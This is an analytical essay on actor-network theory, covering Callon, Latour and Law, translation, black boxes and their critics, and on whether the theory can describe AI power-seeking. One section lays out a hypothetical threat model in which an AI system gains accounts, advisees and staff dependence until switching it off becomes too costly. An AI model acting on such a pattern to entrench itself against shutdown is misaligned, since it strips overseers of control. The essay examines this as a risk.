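# How an AI system could gain power by enrolling people and machines: the actor-network account

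## The theory and the worry about AI

Actor-network theory is an approach in the social study of science and technology. Its practitioners explain scientific facts, machines and power by tracing the links between people and things. Michel Callon and Bruno Latour developed it in Paris from about 1980, and the British sociologist John Law worked on it with them. They held that an actor becomes powerful when others act on its behalf, and that machines, documents and buildings help hold these alliances together. Some people who study the risks of artificial intelligence fear that an AI system could gain influence in much the same way, through the people who use it and the infrastructure around it.

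### Callon, Latour and Law

Callon (1945–2025) trained as a mining engineer. According to the biographical note in Callon's *Science et société les trois traductions* (2003), he then joined the newly founded Centre de sociologie de l'innovation at the École des Mines in Paris, spent his career there and directed it from 1982 to 1994. Latour (1947–2022), a philosopher who had turned to anthropology, worked beside him. Law, born in 1946, had written his thesis on the sociology of protein crystallography. Latour's *On actor-network theory* (1997) dates the group's programme to the start of the 1980s. An early landmark was Latour and Callon's *Unscrewing the Big Leviathan* (1981), an essay that studies how small actors grow into large ones without assuming beforehand which actors are large.

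The group studied scientists and engineers at work, preferably while they were arguing. Latour and the sociologist Steve Woolgar observed researchers at the Salk Institute in California for *Laboratory Life* (1979). Latour later traced the rise of Louis Pasteur through fifty years of articles in three scientific journals. Callon studied a French electricity company's plan for an electric car and three marine biologists' attempt to farm scallops in Brittany.

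This put them at odds with two habits of explanation. One was to explain technology by social forces alone: a theory won or a machine spread because it served some class, profession or interest. Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, objected that sociologists who argued this way treated nature as open to dispute and society as settled. Yet sociologists disagree about classes and interests at least as much as physicists disagree about particles, so society is no firmer a basis for explanation. Latour and Woolgar came to the same view about their own book. Its first subtitle was "The Social Construction of Scientific Facts", but they removed the word "social" in the second edition, as Lezaun (2017) recounts in *Actor-Network Theory*.

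*Notes on the Theory of the Actor Network* (Law, 1992) holds that people sometimes shape a machine and are sometimes shaped by it, and that only studying the particular case will show which. It therefore rejects explaining society by technology alone or technology by society alone.

The TSR2, a British warplane of the 1950s, shows why he thought so. Callon and Law (1997), in *After the individual in society*, describe how the air force wanted two engines for safety, while the navy already had a smaller plane with one, which the Treasury found attractive. The design changed as the argument went back and forth, so social forces plainly mattered. But the air force also wanted to fly from forest clearings, for which vertical take-off would have been ideal. A plane that could do this turned out to be enormous, with high fuel consumption and a short range. No committee could change those physical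 limits, so the requirement had to change.

To keep both kinds of influence in view, Callon proposed describing humans and nonhumans in the same vocabulary, a rule he called *generalized symmetry*. Law presents the rule as an analytical stance, not an ethical one, so adopting it doesn't require treating people like machines. The theory's terms apply to machines from the start, which is one reason to try them on AI.

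### The basic terms

An *actor*, or *actant*, is anything, human or not, that makes a difference to what others do. Law's example is the overhead projector in a lecture hall. It enlarges the lecturer's words on the wall but gives the students no comparable way to answer, so it helps make one person the lecturer and the rest an audience. The projector does not need thoughts or wishes to count as an actor. Lezaun explains that Latour and Callon borrowed "actant" from the linguist A. J. Greimas because "actor" suggests a person.

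A *network* is the set of links that enables an actor to act. In *Sociologie de l'acteur réseau*, an overview of the theory, Callon describes a driver setting off to visit a friend. The driver feels independent, but the trip also depends on oil companies, the engineers who designed the valves, the workers who laid the road, the asphalt itself, rubber that grips when wet, and traffic lights. The essay *Networks*, in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, notes that people in Britain often took the word to mean a social network of contacts among ready-made individuals, whereas Callon and Latour meant links that change whatever they join. In *On recalling ANT*, Latour (1999) was ready to give up the word, complaining that the World Wide Web had led everyone to think of a network as something that carries information without altering it.

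A *black box* is an arrangement so settled that people use it without re-examining it. Law's example is the television. To most viewers it is a single object with few parts. When it breaks down, it becomes a mass of components and human interventions to them, and even more so to the repairer.

The theory's central term is *translation*, the work by which one actor redefines what others want, ties them to its own project and comes to speak for them. Latour and Callon's 1981 definition, which Lezaun quotes, includes negotiation, calculation, persuasion and even violence, if they result in "authority to speak or act on behalf of" someone or something else. Callon divided the process into four moments, which may overlap. A street quarrel can illustrate them.

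Suppose a woman with no formal authority wants her road closed to through traffic. She tells parents who fear for their children, a café owner who wants outdoor tables, and a neighbour who sleeps badly that traffic is their shared problem and her barrier would solve it. This is *problematization*, which means defining others' problems so that one's own project appears as the solution. She then hands out a traffic count and leaflets, partly to keep her neighbours away from a rival group that wants more parking. Callon calls this *interessement*, from the Latin for being in between. The term covers any device or argument that an actor places between its intended allies and whoever else might claim them.

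*Enrollment* happens when the others accept the roles they have been offered. The café owner agrees to keep the petition by the till, and a parent agrees to count cars. In the last moment, *mobilization*, a few spokesmen represent many others, who follow them. The woman goes to the council with two neighbours and speaks for "the street", though most people who live there have never met her. *Dissidence*, in which enrolled actors refuse to keep to their roles, can undo all of this. If delivery vans cannot get past the barrier, the café owner may throw the petition away.

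An *obligatory passage point* is a place, device or actor that others must go through to get what they want. Say the council accepts one application from each street, and the woman is the one who files it. Her neighbours can get their tables or their sleep only through her. She has become the most influential person on the road, and her neighbours' goals have also changed, as with the man at number nine, who used to want a good night's rest and now wants a barrier.

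### What people fear an AI system might do

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it until its outputs score well, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. A system can score well without having the aims its developers had in mind, so the worry is that a capable system could end up with an aim nobody intended. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any aim, so such a system would have a reason to acquire them whatever its aim was. AI researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, and acting on that reason to gain resources or control is called *power-seeking*.

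A program on a server has no body and cannot legally own anything. To gain power, it needs others to do much of the work: a manager who gives it access to accounts, a customer who acts on its advice, an official who stops checking its figures, other programs that carry out its instructions, and staff who keep the data centre running. Few of these people need to know that they are helping it gain power, and each may be getting something useful in return. As more people arrange their work around the system, switching it off would disrupt more of that work, and those with the authority to do so would have more to lose. In the worst case, the losses would be too great for anyone to accept.

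In this story, the system must have aims of some kind that steer what it does over time, but it need not be conscious or hate anyone. Without such aims, there is still a different danger, that a company or a government could use an obedient AI system to gain power for itself.

### Why compare them, and why the comparison may fail

Actor-network theory and the worry about AI both describe a weak actor that grows strong through others. Law argues that Napoleons are no different in kind from small-time hustlers, nor IBM from a whelk stall, and that if some are bigger, sociologists should find out how they got that way. An AI system that begins as one product among many and becomes indispensable to a ministry would be an example. Actor-network theorists also have long practice in describing alliances of people and equipment, which much of political theory leaves out.

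Those who worry about AI start from a goal and work out what a system with that goal would do, whereas Callon starts from the links between actors. He calls his three biologists' origins and motives "of little importance" at the start of his story. He adds that it would be absurd to describe actors as settling their identities and goals independently of one another, since these form and change only during action.

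Callon and Law extend this argument with the example of an energetic laboratory director they call Andrew, whom everybody regards as a strategist. They imagine taking away his telephones, secretary, reports, trains and flights, and having his staff treat him as a porter. Andrew could then no longer enroll anyone or calculate anything, so they conclude that the capacity for strategy belongs to the whole arrangement of people and equipment, not to the man. If they are right, an AI system's strategy would also belong to the whole arrangement that the system is part of, and it would be a mistake to look for it inside the system.

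The thought experiment supports a weaker conclusion than Callon and Law draw from it. Without his telephone, Andrew loses his means of acting, but he would presumably still want his laboratory to do well, and he might try to get the telephone back. An AI risk researcher could accept everything Callon and Law say about capacity and still ask about motives. Callon could leave his biologists' motives aside because no reader doubted that they had some, but whether an AI system has aims of its own, and whether those aims are stable, is a large part of the dispute.

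Actor-network theory may also be no help in telling a dangerous machine from a harmless one, even if it describes both accurately. Because actor-network theorists do not begin from goals, they can describe a scheming machine in the same terms as a payroll program, which nobody fears is plotting. The program also stands between employees and something they want, staff reorganise their work around it, and removing it is expensive.

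### Three ways to read the theory

How much this matters depends on what the theory is used for. On the most ambitious reading, it is a causal model of how an AI system would gain power. It would then have to identify conditions under which enrollment succeeds or fails, and experiments and case studies could prove it wrong. The founders' texts give this reading some support. Callon ends his scallop paper by claiming that his terms explain how a few come to speak for many. Law lists several general findings, including that relations last longer when people build them into durable materials, and that translation works better when those doing it anticipate how others will react. On that account, a system good at predicting its users' responses should keep its allies longer.

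But Law himself qualifies these findings. He points out that prison walls hold prisoners only while there are guards, and that translation in general is "contingent, local and variable". He and Callon later wrote that the success of any action is irreducibly specific to its case, a view that is hard to draw predictions from.

On a more modest reading, the theory is a vocabulary for describing how an AI system gains power once other evidence has shown that this is happening. Latour would have preferred this reading. In 1999 he called the approach "a method and not a theory", a crude way of learning from actors without deciding beforehand what they are, and he said it had never been meant to explain their behaviour. The vocabulary can still prompt useful questions. Someone who knows the word "interessement" will ask which other sources of advice a chatbot has displaced, and someone who knows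 "mobilization" will ask who claims to speak for its users. But the vocabulary gives no reason to expect that an AI system will gain power, since the same words also describe failed attempts.

Finally, the theory may give a reason to look at firms and users instead of the AI. Callon treats a drive to Lake Geneva as the joint work of the driver, oil companies and road crews. By the same reasoning, "the AI persuaded the minister" is shorthand for the joint work of a model, the company that trained it and profits from it, the civil servants who bought it, the data centre, and a minister with little time to read. The shorthand leaves out people who could have decided differently.

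This reading appeals to people who suspect that talk of power-seeking machines understates companies' responsibility, but it fits the theory poorly. Generalized symmetry rules out deciding in advance that the humans are the real actors, so leaving the machine out of the account means going back to explaining technology by social forces alone. Some sociologists also doubt that the approach works well for studying powerful institutions. *What has become of critique* argues that the theory's flat, symmetrical way of describing everything makes it poorly suited to studying social structures, and that a more plainly realist sociology would be better at examining the centres of power. If so, a reader concerned mainly with the AI companies might do better to start with their ownership and finances.

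## Power as a result of other people's actions

Callon and Latour began their study of centres of power with the largest, the state. The Leviathan in *Unscrewing the Big Leviathan* is the state as the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes imagined it in 1651. Callon and Latour treated Hobbes's sovereign as the model for any actor that grows large, whether a king or an electricity company, and asked what keeps such an actor large. Five years after that paper, Latour wrote a companion piece about what happens to an order after someone gives it. These two papers contain most of the early theory's ideas about power and most of what its critics object to.

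### Hobbes's sovereign

Hobbes supposed that people without a government would be roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with a few friends. They would also be afraid, and to escape that fear, each agrees with all the others to let one man or one assembly act in everyone's name. From then on, the sovereign's decisions count as their own. A man made sovereign in this way is powerful because a great many people now treat his words as theirs, though he is still a man of ordinary size.

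Latour and Callon liked Hobbes's starting point because he begins with equals, ends with a giant, and explains how the giant came about. They read the social contract as the first theory of translation, though an unrealistically tidy one. Hobbes's people all agree together, once, to a single spokesman, whereas real people back several spokesmen at a time, set conditions, and change their minds.

Hobbes also neglects the sovereign's equipment. He wrote that covenants without the sword are "but words", so he knew that a promise alone would not keep anyone obedient. But a sovereign also needs someone to carry the sword, a palace to speak from, scribes, and files that outlast people's memory of what they agreed to. Latour and Callon include all of these in their account of the sovereign's power.

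Latour and Callon refused to assume beforehand which actors are large. *Networks* describes how sociologists had instead arranged the world in levels, from individuals up through institutions and national societies to global society, and treated each level as the frame for the one beneath it. Latour and Callon complained that researchers changed their method when they moved from small actors to large ones, interviewing a shopkeeper, for example, but constructing a theory to explain a state. In an essay on laboratories, Latour (1999) asks readers only to set aside their belief in the difference between large and small actors while they read, not to deny that it exists.

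### Baboons and black boxes

Latour and Callon examined what the equipment contributes by considering a society without it, that of baboons. A baboon can threaten, groom, follow and make friends, but it has no walls, uniforms or written agreements. Its alliances last only as long as the allies keep them up, so a male has to keep checking whether he still has supporters.

Latour later expanded this comparison in *Reassembling the Social* (2005), using the primatologist Shirley Strum's fieldwork. Strum had reported, to the disbelief of some colleagues, that the males in her baboon troop had no dominance hierarchy and that finesse and favours worked better than force. Latour concluded that baboons need enormous daily effort to maintain whatever order they have, while people achieve more with less effort because they tie their relationships to things. Borrowing from Hobbes and Rousseau, he wrote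 that no giant is so strong that a dwarf cannot overcome him in his sleep, so lasting power needs helpers that don't sleep.

Latour's contrast between baboons and humans is weaker than he made it sound. Primatologists who followed other troops of savanna baboons for decades found that a daughter usually ranks just below her mother, and that these female rankings can stay much the same for years. So some inequality can last without tools. The contrast is stronger for power at a distance. Humans routinely use letters, garrisons and ledgers to rule people far away, which no baboon has ever done with another troop.

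Latour and Callon argue that a large actor is a small actor sitting on top of many black boxes, which are settled arrangements that nobody reopens. A transport minister can announce a new road toll because it is already settled that civil servants will draft the rules, that courts will recognise them and that cameras can read number plates. A baboon in her position would first have to establish its friendships. In this respect the minister's world is simpler, because she has fewer things to negotiate and can spend her time on new ones.

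The black boxes do not always stay closed, however. If the cameras start misreading plates, or the courts doubt the law, the minister has to argue again about matters she had been able to ignore. Her power depends on how many such arguments she can avoid having at once.

### EDF, Renault and the electric car

Their main human example is a quarrel between two French companies, Renault and the state electricity company, Électricité de France (EDF). In the early 1970s EDF engineers drew up a plan for an electric car. The plan also described a France in which city people had tired of noise and exhaust fumes and no longer wanted a car to show off with. The Compagnie Générale d'Électricité would develop the batteries and motors, and Renault, a major maker of petrol cars, would build the bodies.

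If everyone had accepted these roles, Renault would have shrunk to a supplier of body shells for somebody else's product. At first it had no good answer, but then its engineers began to challenge, one by one, the claims EDF had presented as settled. They questioned whether the fuel cells would ever work well enough, and their doubts gained support when the cheap catalysts on which the plan relied became contaminated. They also questioned whether the public had turned against the ordinary car, and argued that engineers could clean up the petrol engine. By the middle of the decade EDF's plan had failed, and the two companies had returned to their old roles of selling electricity and being a great carmaker.

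The paper's title accuses sociologists of helping large actors to grow, and this case shows why. EDF's engineers needed people to believe that France was becoming a new kind of society, so any sociologist who announced the same thing was doing part of their work. Callon later observed that EDF and Renault had in effect argued over sociology. EDF's forecast resembled the theories of Alain Touraine, who wrote about new social movements and the end of industrial society, while Renault's resembled those of Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that people use goods such as cars to mark their social standing.

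The episode is good evidence that relative size can change fast, and that a firm can become less important in other people's plans before it loses any factories. It is weaker evidence that size consists only of alliances, because throughout the quarrel Renault kept its plants, its dealers and millions of drivers who already knew how to use a petrol pump. Latour and Callon can call these black boxes that stayed shut, but a more conventional sociologist would call them the advantages of an established industry and would have expected Renault to win.

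### Holding power and exercising it

Latour (1986), in *The power of associations*, begins with a paradox. Someone whose power nobody acts on can do nothing, and when someone does exercise power, other people carry out the actions. Latour's example was Amin Gemayel, who was president of Lebanon during its civil war. Gemayel officially had power over the country, but in practice he had very little because so few people acted on his orders. A more powerful president would also only have given orders, but more people would have followed them.

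David Hume made this observation long before Latour. He pointed out in 1741 that a sultan might drive his subjects like animals by force, but had to lead his guards by their opinion, since there was nobody left to force them. Latour extended the point from the guards to every person an order passes through, and concluded that power is a name for the fact that people obeyed and cannot explain why they did. *What has become of critique* quotes him calling the word a "stop gap solution to cover our ignorance".

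Half of Latour's paradox, that someone who merely has power is powerless, is too simple. A tax inspector may keep a shop's accounts honest for years without ever visiting, because the shopkeeper knows what a visit could lead to. The inspector has a power that goes unused, and the philosopher Peter Morriss used the term "exercise fallacy" for equating having a power with using it. Latour could reply that the shopkeeper's caution depends on what clerks, judges and bailiffs would do if called upon. But his claim would then cover what people would do as well as what they do, and a researcher who follows actors around will find those hypothetical actions hard to observe.

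Latour thought most people explain obedience with what he called the *diffusion model*. In this model, the source of an order, a machine or an idea gives it a force that keeps it moving through society unless something slows it down. The original push is enough to explain success, so investigators only have to explain failure, which they do by looking for resistance, such as ignorance, bad communication or groups whose interests the order offends.

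Latour proposed a *translation model* in its place. In this model, an order has no momentum and moves only when someone passes it on for reasons of their own. Anyone in the chain may drop it, delay it, improve it or change it to suit their purposes. The first person contributes no more energy than the fortieth, just as an excellent first pass doesn't carry a rugby ball to the try line. Orders rarely travel far without being changed, and when one does, that needs explaining.

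Suppose a hospital manager orders nurses to record every dose of medicine in a new computer system, and a year later nearly all doses are recorded there. On the diffusion model, the manager's authority explains why most wards complied, and only the two that didn't need further explanation. Someone using the translation model would also look at what happened on the wards that complied. On one, the senior nurse likes the system because it settles her arguments with the pharmacy. On another, the nurses enter the whole shift's doses from memory at seven in the evening, so they are following a changed version of the order. A contractor has added a compulsory field that nobody asked for, which the auditors have come to like. The manager can truthfully tell the board that the new policy worked, but that result includes a lot that other people did without the manager's knowledge.

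A year later, in *Science in Action*, Latour applied the same contrast to scientific facts and machines, which people also describe as spreading by their own merits. He noticed that if the diffusion model were right, all the force would have to come from whoever started the process, so people treat inventors as geniuses. A good machine would also spread everywhere, so when one doesn't, people blame resistance from something called "society".

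That suspicion of "society" runs through the 1986 paper too. Sociologists usually hope for what Latour called an *ostensive* definition of society, one that an outside observer could in principle establish by looking carefully enough. He argued for a *performative* definition, in which society is whatever people, including sociologists, manage to make of it. If power consists of getting others to act, then one way to get it is to persuade them of what their society is like and who belongs in it, as EDF's engineers had understood.

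### How far an order gets

The following calculation, which is not Latour's and uses invented numbers, shows how much the translation model leaves to explain. Suppose an order must pass through a line of people, each of whom does as asked with probability 0.95, whatever the others do. The chance that the order gets through *n* people is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.60 for 10 people and 0.21 for 30. With 14 or more people, the order is more likely to fail than to get through.

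Most employers would consider everyone in this line dependable, yet an order that has to pass through 30 links fails about four times in five. An investigator using the diffusion model would look for the person responsible and find someone who had made an ordinary mistake. For the order to have a 95% chance of getting through all 30 links, each link could fail only about once in 600 attempts.

Organisations can get closer to that figure. A supervisor might notice four out of five refusals and give each of those tasks to a substitute who is as willing as the rest, which raises the reliability of each link to 0.988. Or the organisation might use a durable device, such as software that deducts tax from every wage before the employee receives it. A device that works 999 times in 1,000 hardly weakens the chain.

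| What each link is like | Chance of surviving 10 links | Chance of surviving 30 links |
|---|---|---|
| A person who complies with probability 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| The same person, with a supervisor who finds substitutes | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| A device that works with probability 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| People who all comply on 95 days in 100 and all refuse on the other 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Few organisations can replace every link with a device, but they don't need to. If devices replace people at 20 of the 30 links, the order survives with probability 0.59, almost as if the chain had only ten links. This arithmetic explains Latour and Callon's interest in durable materials and in delegation, the theory's term for handing tasks to devices. The calculation leaves out the work of keeping the devices running, which takes people with reasons of their own. It also leaves out that a device will pass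 on a mistaken order as reliably as a sensible one.

In Latour's model, people can change an order as they pass it on. The calculation leaves this out because it lets them only comply or refuse. In the hospital nobody refused, and the order reached every ward, but people had changed it along the way into several different orders, some of them better than the original. So even when everyone in a chain passes an order on, the result can be something that the person at the top would not recognise.

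It also assumes that each person decides independently, and the last row of the table shows how much the result depends on that. People in that row comply 95 per cent of the time, as in the first row, but they all comply or all refuse on the same days, so the length of the chain doesn't affect whether an order gets through. Armies behave this way, since soldiers mostly obey when they see their neighbours obeying, and a mutiny can spread through a regiment in an afternoon.

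If thirty clerks must each approve a payment, there are thirty separate chances that someone will refuse a dishonest instruction. Thirty copies of one AI model share the same training, so whatever persuades one of them may well persuade the rest. A government that replaced its clerks with such copies would have its instructions carried out more reliably, but it would lose a safeguard it may not have known it had.

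Separate people often comply together because of something outside the chain, such as a shared employer, the same law, or the need to pay rent. Latour's critics think he has no good way to talk about this.

### Class, ownership and inequality

The critics' case is clearest where nobody gives an order. When a tenant pays the monthly rent, a researcher who follows the links will find a lease, a bank transfer, a lock on the door and a court that could order an eviction. A Marxist will ask why one person is a tenant and the other an owner, and will answer that a few people own most of the city's housing while many own none. Even before the two meet, that distribution shapes what each can accept or refuse. It explains thousands of leases at once, without anyone having to pass an order down a chain.

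Several of the best-known criticisms of this kind are aimed more widely than actor-network theory, at *new materialism*, a group of philosophies that hold that matter itself can act. Lettow (2017), in *Turning the turn*, distinguishes materialisms that make claims about what matter is from those that begin with human practice, and urges critical theorists to give up the turn to matter itself. Rekret, in *A critique of new materialism*, argues that such theories offer little help in understanding how relations between human and non-human nature are changing. Rekret's examples are Jane Bennett, Rosi Braidotti and Karen Barad, not Latour.

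Their objections apply to Latour only to the extent that he shares the view they criticize. Choat, who counts Rekret among the Marxists who reject new materialism outright, identifies that view as a "flat" ontology, one that places everything that exists on a single level. Latour shares something like it, at least as a rule of method, since he tells researchers to keep the social flat. In a flat description of a coal mine, the owner, the miner and the lamp all appear as actors with links to one another. The owner's power to close the mine, which the miner lacks, appears as one more link among hundreds.

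Critical realists criticize actor-network theory by name. They hold that things have real powers whether or not anyone observes them, and many critical realists count social structures among these things. *Searching for realism, structure, and agency in Actor Network Theory* (Elder-Vass, 2008) took up the dispute in a sociology journal. Elsewhere, Elder-Vass concedes a good deal to Latour, agreeing that philosophers of society have ignored the part that material objects play in social structures. But Elder-Vass sees this as a reason to include objects in the idea of structure, while Latour would abandon the idea. *What has become of critique* adds the examples of Apple, the European Central Bank and the Vatican, which have no single physical boundary but do have properties that matter and that an account of the modern world could hardly leave out.

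The same article defends more abstract terms, such as patriarchy. Suppose a sociologist finds, from interviews and surveys, that women in some country earn less than men, suffer more sexual violence and cannot inherit land. "Patriarchy" is a reasonable name for this persistent pattern, even though she has not discovered a hidden entity that causes it. *La politique des science studies*, which gives the views of the historian of science Dominique Pestre, makes a related complaint about symmetry. Actors differ greatly in their capacity to make or unmake worlds, and Pestre recommends that researchers alternate between several frames to keep this in view.

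In *Reassembling the Social*, Latour imagines exasperated readers asking what he has done with power and domination. He agrees that inequalities exist and weigh as heavily as the pyramids, but denies that this makes them an explanation. In his view, sociologists who cite domination to explain why people obey treat the thing that needs explaining as the cause. They also treat society as what holds people together, when he thinks it is the result of other connections. Law likewise treats the economy as something to be explained, and describes it as a patterned network of people, machines, texts and money.

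Latour also objects to the sociologists' "society" on practical grounds, comparing it to a container ship that no inspector is allowed to board. The ship might carry weapons or nothing, and people who rely on the concept of "society" cannot tell whether the forces they cite are still at work or stopped years ago. He says that when researchers are told a system or an empire is responsible, they should ask in which building and office the action happens, and how to get there.

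He is right that power needs an explanation, and even *What has become of critique* grants that calling an institution powerful explains little about how it gets its way. Someone who blames an eviction on capitalism only starts to explain it when they name the change in the law, the lender who called in the loan and the court that hears forty cases in a morning. A tenants' union could use those details to decide where to send a lawyer.

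But Latour goes too far if he means that a result cannot also be a cause. Past floods carved a river's bed, and the bed explains where the next flood will go. Deeds, wars and marriages may have produced the distribution of land in 1900, but that distribution still helps to explain who paid rent in 1901. His argument defeats the circular explanation that society lasts because it is durable. Most of his opponents can avoid this circularity by specifying which earlier conditions explain which later ones.

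He partly admits this. *What has become of critique* quotes him saying it would be "silly as well as pedantic" to give up the ordinary vocabulary of sociology, which works well for whatever people have already assembled. The article then raises the reasonable question of how to tell what has already been assembled. One test is to change the people and see whether the result stays the same. If every landlord in a city sold to a new landlord and every tenant swapped flats, many tenants would still pay rent to a few landlords. The pattern of ownership therefore explains something that a list of the particular people and their links does not.

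That test doesn't require the realists' stronger doctrine that structures have causal powers of their own, beyond those of the people and things in them. Hansson Wahlberg (2014), in *Elder-Vass on the Causal Power of Social Structures*, argues that Elder-Vass fails to show that structures have such powers, or even that they exist. That may be right, but a Marxist could accept it and still say that people's positions relative to one another, such as who owns the flat and who can afford to lose it, explain much of what they do.

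Strum's account of baboons also helps the critics' case. In the passage that Latour reprints, she remarks that no member of the troop could control essential resources, since each animal got its own food, water and place in the shade. Latour uses the troop to show what life is like without durable things, but it is also life without property. He would answer, correctly, that property consists of fences, deeds and land registers. Yet the same materials can leave people with very different amounts of power. Suppose two valleys have identical fences, and registers made of the same paper and ink. If one register lists each family as the owner of a plot, and the other lists a single family as the owner of every plot, then in the second valley that family can starve the rest.

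A thorough actor-network study would record the names, since the register is part of the network. So the theory can describe structural power, and the charge that it dissolves such power is too strong. But it gives researchers no reason to look there first, because it ranks no kind of link above another. A researcher who wanted to know how an AI system had come to run a benefits office would learn a lot by tracing every screen, password and form, but would also need to know what happens to a clerk who overrules the system. One office might require only a sentence of explanation, while another with the same software counts each clerk's overrides and doesn't renew the contracts of those who make too many.

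## Latour's essay on Machiavelli and machines

Niccolò Machiavelli's *The Prince*, written in 1513, advises rulers on how to win a state and keep it. Most of the advice concerns people: nobles, soldiers, ministers and subjects. In *The Prince for Machines as well as for Machinations*, Latour (1988) used Machiavelli's book to discuss how a society might control its technology. He argued that nobody can clearly separate a machine's social context from its technical content. He also proposed redefining politics as the well-being of assemblies of humans and nonhumans.

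### What Latour takes from Machiavelli

Machiavelli described how rulers behave, including how they lie, and wrote little about how they ought to behave. This appealed to the founders of actor-network theory. Spinuzzi (2004), in *Reading:: The Prince*, recalls that Callon, Law and their colleague Arie Rip praised Machiavelli as a sensible ethnographer. They wanted to write about scientists and engineers in the same way, as people who look for allies and try to keep them.

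Allies are hard to keep. Machiavelli warned that subjects who love a prince will abandon him when it suits them, so he advised princes to rely on fear, which lasts longer. But a rival can bribe the men who carry out the punishments. Like the baboons, a prince without equipment has to keep winning his allies back, so Latour adds machines to the prince's resources. Schuster (1989), a critic, quotes Latour's rule that the winner of a scientific dispute is whoever can muster the "largest number of well aligned and faithful allies". These allies include microbes, instruments and machines.

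The rule gives no method for counting allies or for deciding whether one steel door counts for more than ten guards. If we can only tell which allies were faithful by seeing who won, the rule can't predict a winner. It is better taken as advice to look at each side's equipment before explaining a victory by the victor's cunning.

Machiavelli himself considered equipment in his chapter on fortresses, where he discusses Caterina Sforza, the countess of Forlì. After conspirators murdered her husband, she held out in her fortress until help came from Milan. When Cesare Borgia attacked some years later, her own people turned against her and the fortress did little to protect her. Machiavelli concluded that not being hated by the people is the best fortress. So a prince's nonhuman allies may be steadier than his human ones, but their value to him can still depend on the humans.

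### A tunnel as a political decision

The Paris métro shows how a technical choice can settle a political contest. In the late nineteenth century the city wanted a local railway, while the national government and the big railway companies wanted lines that would connect with theirs. In the usual account, the city had to accept the same distance between the rails as the main lines, but it got its way partly by building tunnels too narrow for main-line carriages. Métro trains are about 2.4 metres wide, and the first line opened in 1900.

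A by-law that kept the companies out would have lasted only until a friendlier council repealed it, whereas the companies would have had to dig up Paris to undo the tunnels. When planners in the 1960s wanted suburban trains to cross the centre, they bored new, larger tunnels.

The width of the métro tunnels was an engineering specification that also worked like a clause in a treaty, so it belongs to both the political and the engineering history of the métro. By the 1960s, most engineers would probably have seen it as a fact about the ground they had to work in, rather than as a municipal policy.

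The story wrongly makes the city sound like a single clever prince. In *Decision Network*, Desabres used the engineers' and prefects' reports and the contractors' letters to examine who decided what during the building. The candidates were private entrepreneurs, the capital's double administration and the city's own public works engineers, and at one stage the entrepreneurs formed an alliance against the city. Running the trains also took rules as well as concrete. According to Chatzis (1995), in *Hommes, objets, organisations*, the engineers who managed the métro wrote some of their rules into automatic equipment and others into job descriptions and the messages that staff exchanged.

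The narrow tunnels also constrained the city, which had won the dispute. Narrow trains carry fewer passengers, and the city could not freely run its trains through the wide suburban tunnels, just as the companies could not run theirs under Paris. A ruler who builds a decision into infrastructure makes it expensive to reverse, even for himself.

### The door at La Villette

In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour (1992) used the example of a door in Paris to explain how people delegate tasks and rules to devices. The door led to the offices of historians of technology, and visitors kept leaving it open in February.

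One way to keep a door closed is to train every visitor to shut it, which has never worked. Another is to hire a porter, so that only one person needs discipline. But a porter costs money, and the arrangement fails if he wanders off, which he may do even after two months of good service. A strong spring is cheaper and stays in place, but it slams the door. Regular visitors learn to keep their distance from the person in front, and strangers get bloody noses. Latour calls the behaviour that a device requires of people *prescription*.

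Latour admires the hydraulic door-closer. Its piston stores some of the energy from each person's push and releases it slowly to close the door. Everyone who enters has to supply a little energy, whatever they think about it, so Latour's colleagues called the closer an obligatory passage point. But Latour's grandmother and small nephews could not push hard enough to get in unaided, and anyone carrying a heavy parcel had trouble.

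To measure what a device contributes, Latour suggests imagining what people would have to do without it. Without hinges, they would have to knock a hole in the wall and brick it up again every time someone came in. The test is useful, but its result depends on the imagined alternative. A hinge saves an enormous amount of work compared with bricklaying, but rather little compared with a heavy curtain.

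Latour writes that hinges have an inertia that porters lack, since most of the work is over once a carpenter has fitted them. Schuster, on the other hand, agrees with Latour's earlier claim that machines have no inertia, so that their continued working needs explaining as much as their breakdown does. Both claims are reasonable if inertia is a matter of degree. A hinge needs much less attention than a porter, but it still needs oil. At La Villette the closer eventually failed, and someone put up a notice announcing that it was on strike and begging people, for God's sake, to shut the door. (Latour also found a French business school where the students themselves went on strike, for five days, to get a door-closer for their freezing cafeteria.)

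### Seat belts and the people who disconnect them

Latour calls the rule that designers build into a device its *program of action*. For a seat belt, the program is that if the car is moving, the driver is wearing the belt. An *antiprogram* is what people do to defeat the program. Latour thought that a device makes little sense without its antiprograms, just as a tennis match makes little sense if you can see only half the court.

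Latour's own car flashed a red light at him and then sounded an alarm so unpleasant that he fastened his seat belt after twenty seconds. A stricter design uses a sensor to stop the engine from starting until the driver has buckled up. In Latour's telling, he has his mechanic disconnect the sensor. The engineers respond with a belt that straps the driver in whenever the door closes, and he can avoid being strapped in only by driving with the door open.

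The United States required these sensors on most new cars of the 1974 model year. Many drivers had them disconnected, and others complained to their representatives. Before the end of 1974, Congress had forbidden regulators to require the sensors or any buzzer lasting more than eight seconds. The engineers had made the device harder to ignore, and people who had never minded a warning light now opposed them.

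Latour charts such contests using a method adapted from linguistics. One axis, *association*, shows how many people and things a program ties together, and the other, *substitution*, shows the replacements its designers make. He claims that nobody can extend a program's associations far without making substitutions. To add the unwilling drivers to those already wearing belts, engineers had to replace a light with an alarm and the alarm with a switch. Each replacement also brought in new parties, such as mechanics or Congress, whose cooperation the engineers then needed.

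The makers of an old Berlin lock faced a similar trade-off. Tenants kept forgetting to lock the street door behind them, so blacksmiths made a key with a bit at both ends. After unlocking the door, a tenant could get the key back only by pushing it through the lock and turning it from the other side, which locked the door again. But a malicious tenant could turn the key while the door stood open, so that the bolt stuck out and kept the door from closing, and anyone could walk in.

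Designers can choose how much to leave to people's consent. To slow traffic at roadworks, they can use a sign, a mechanical figure that waves a red flag, or a hump that will wreck the suspension of anyone who ignores it. A driver has to understand the sign and decide to obey it, but the hump works even on drivers who can't read. Some devices between these extremes depend on the authority of the people they imitate. Latour quotes a newspaper report that cardboard police officers in Denmark had cut speeding by a third. The police planned to replace the cut-outs with real officers from time to time, presumably because drivers would otherwise stop believing in them.

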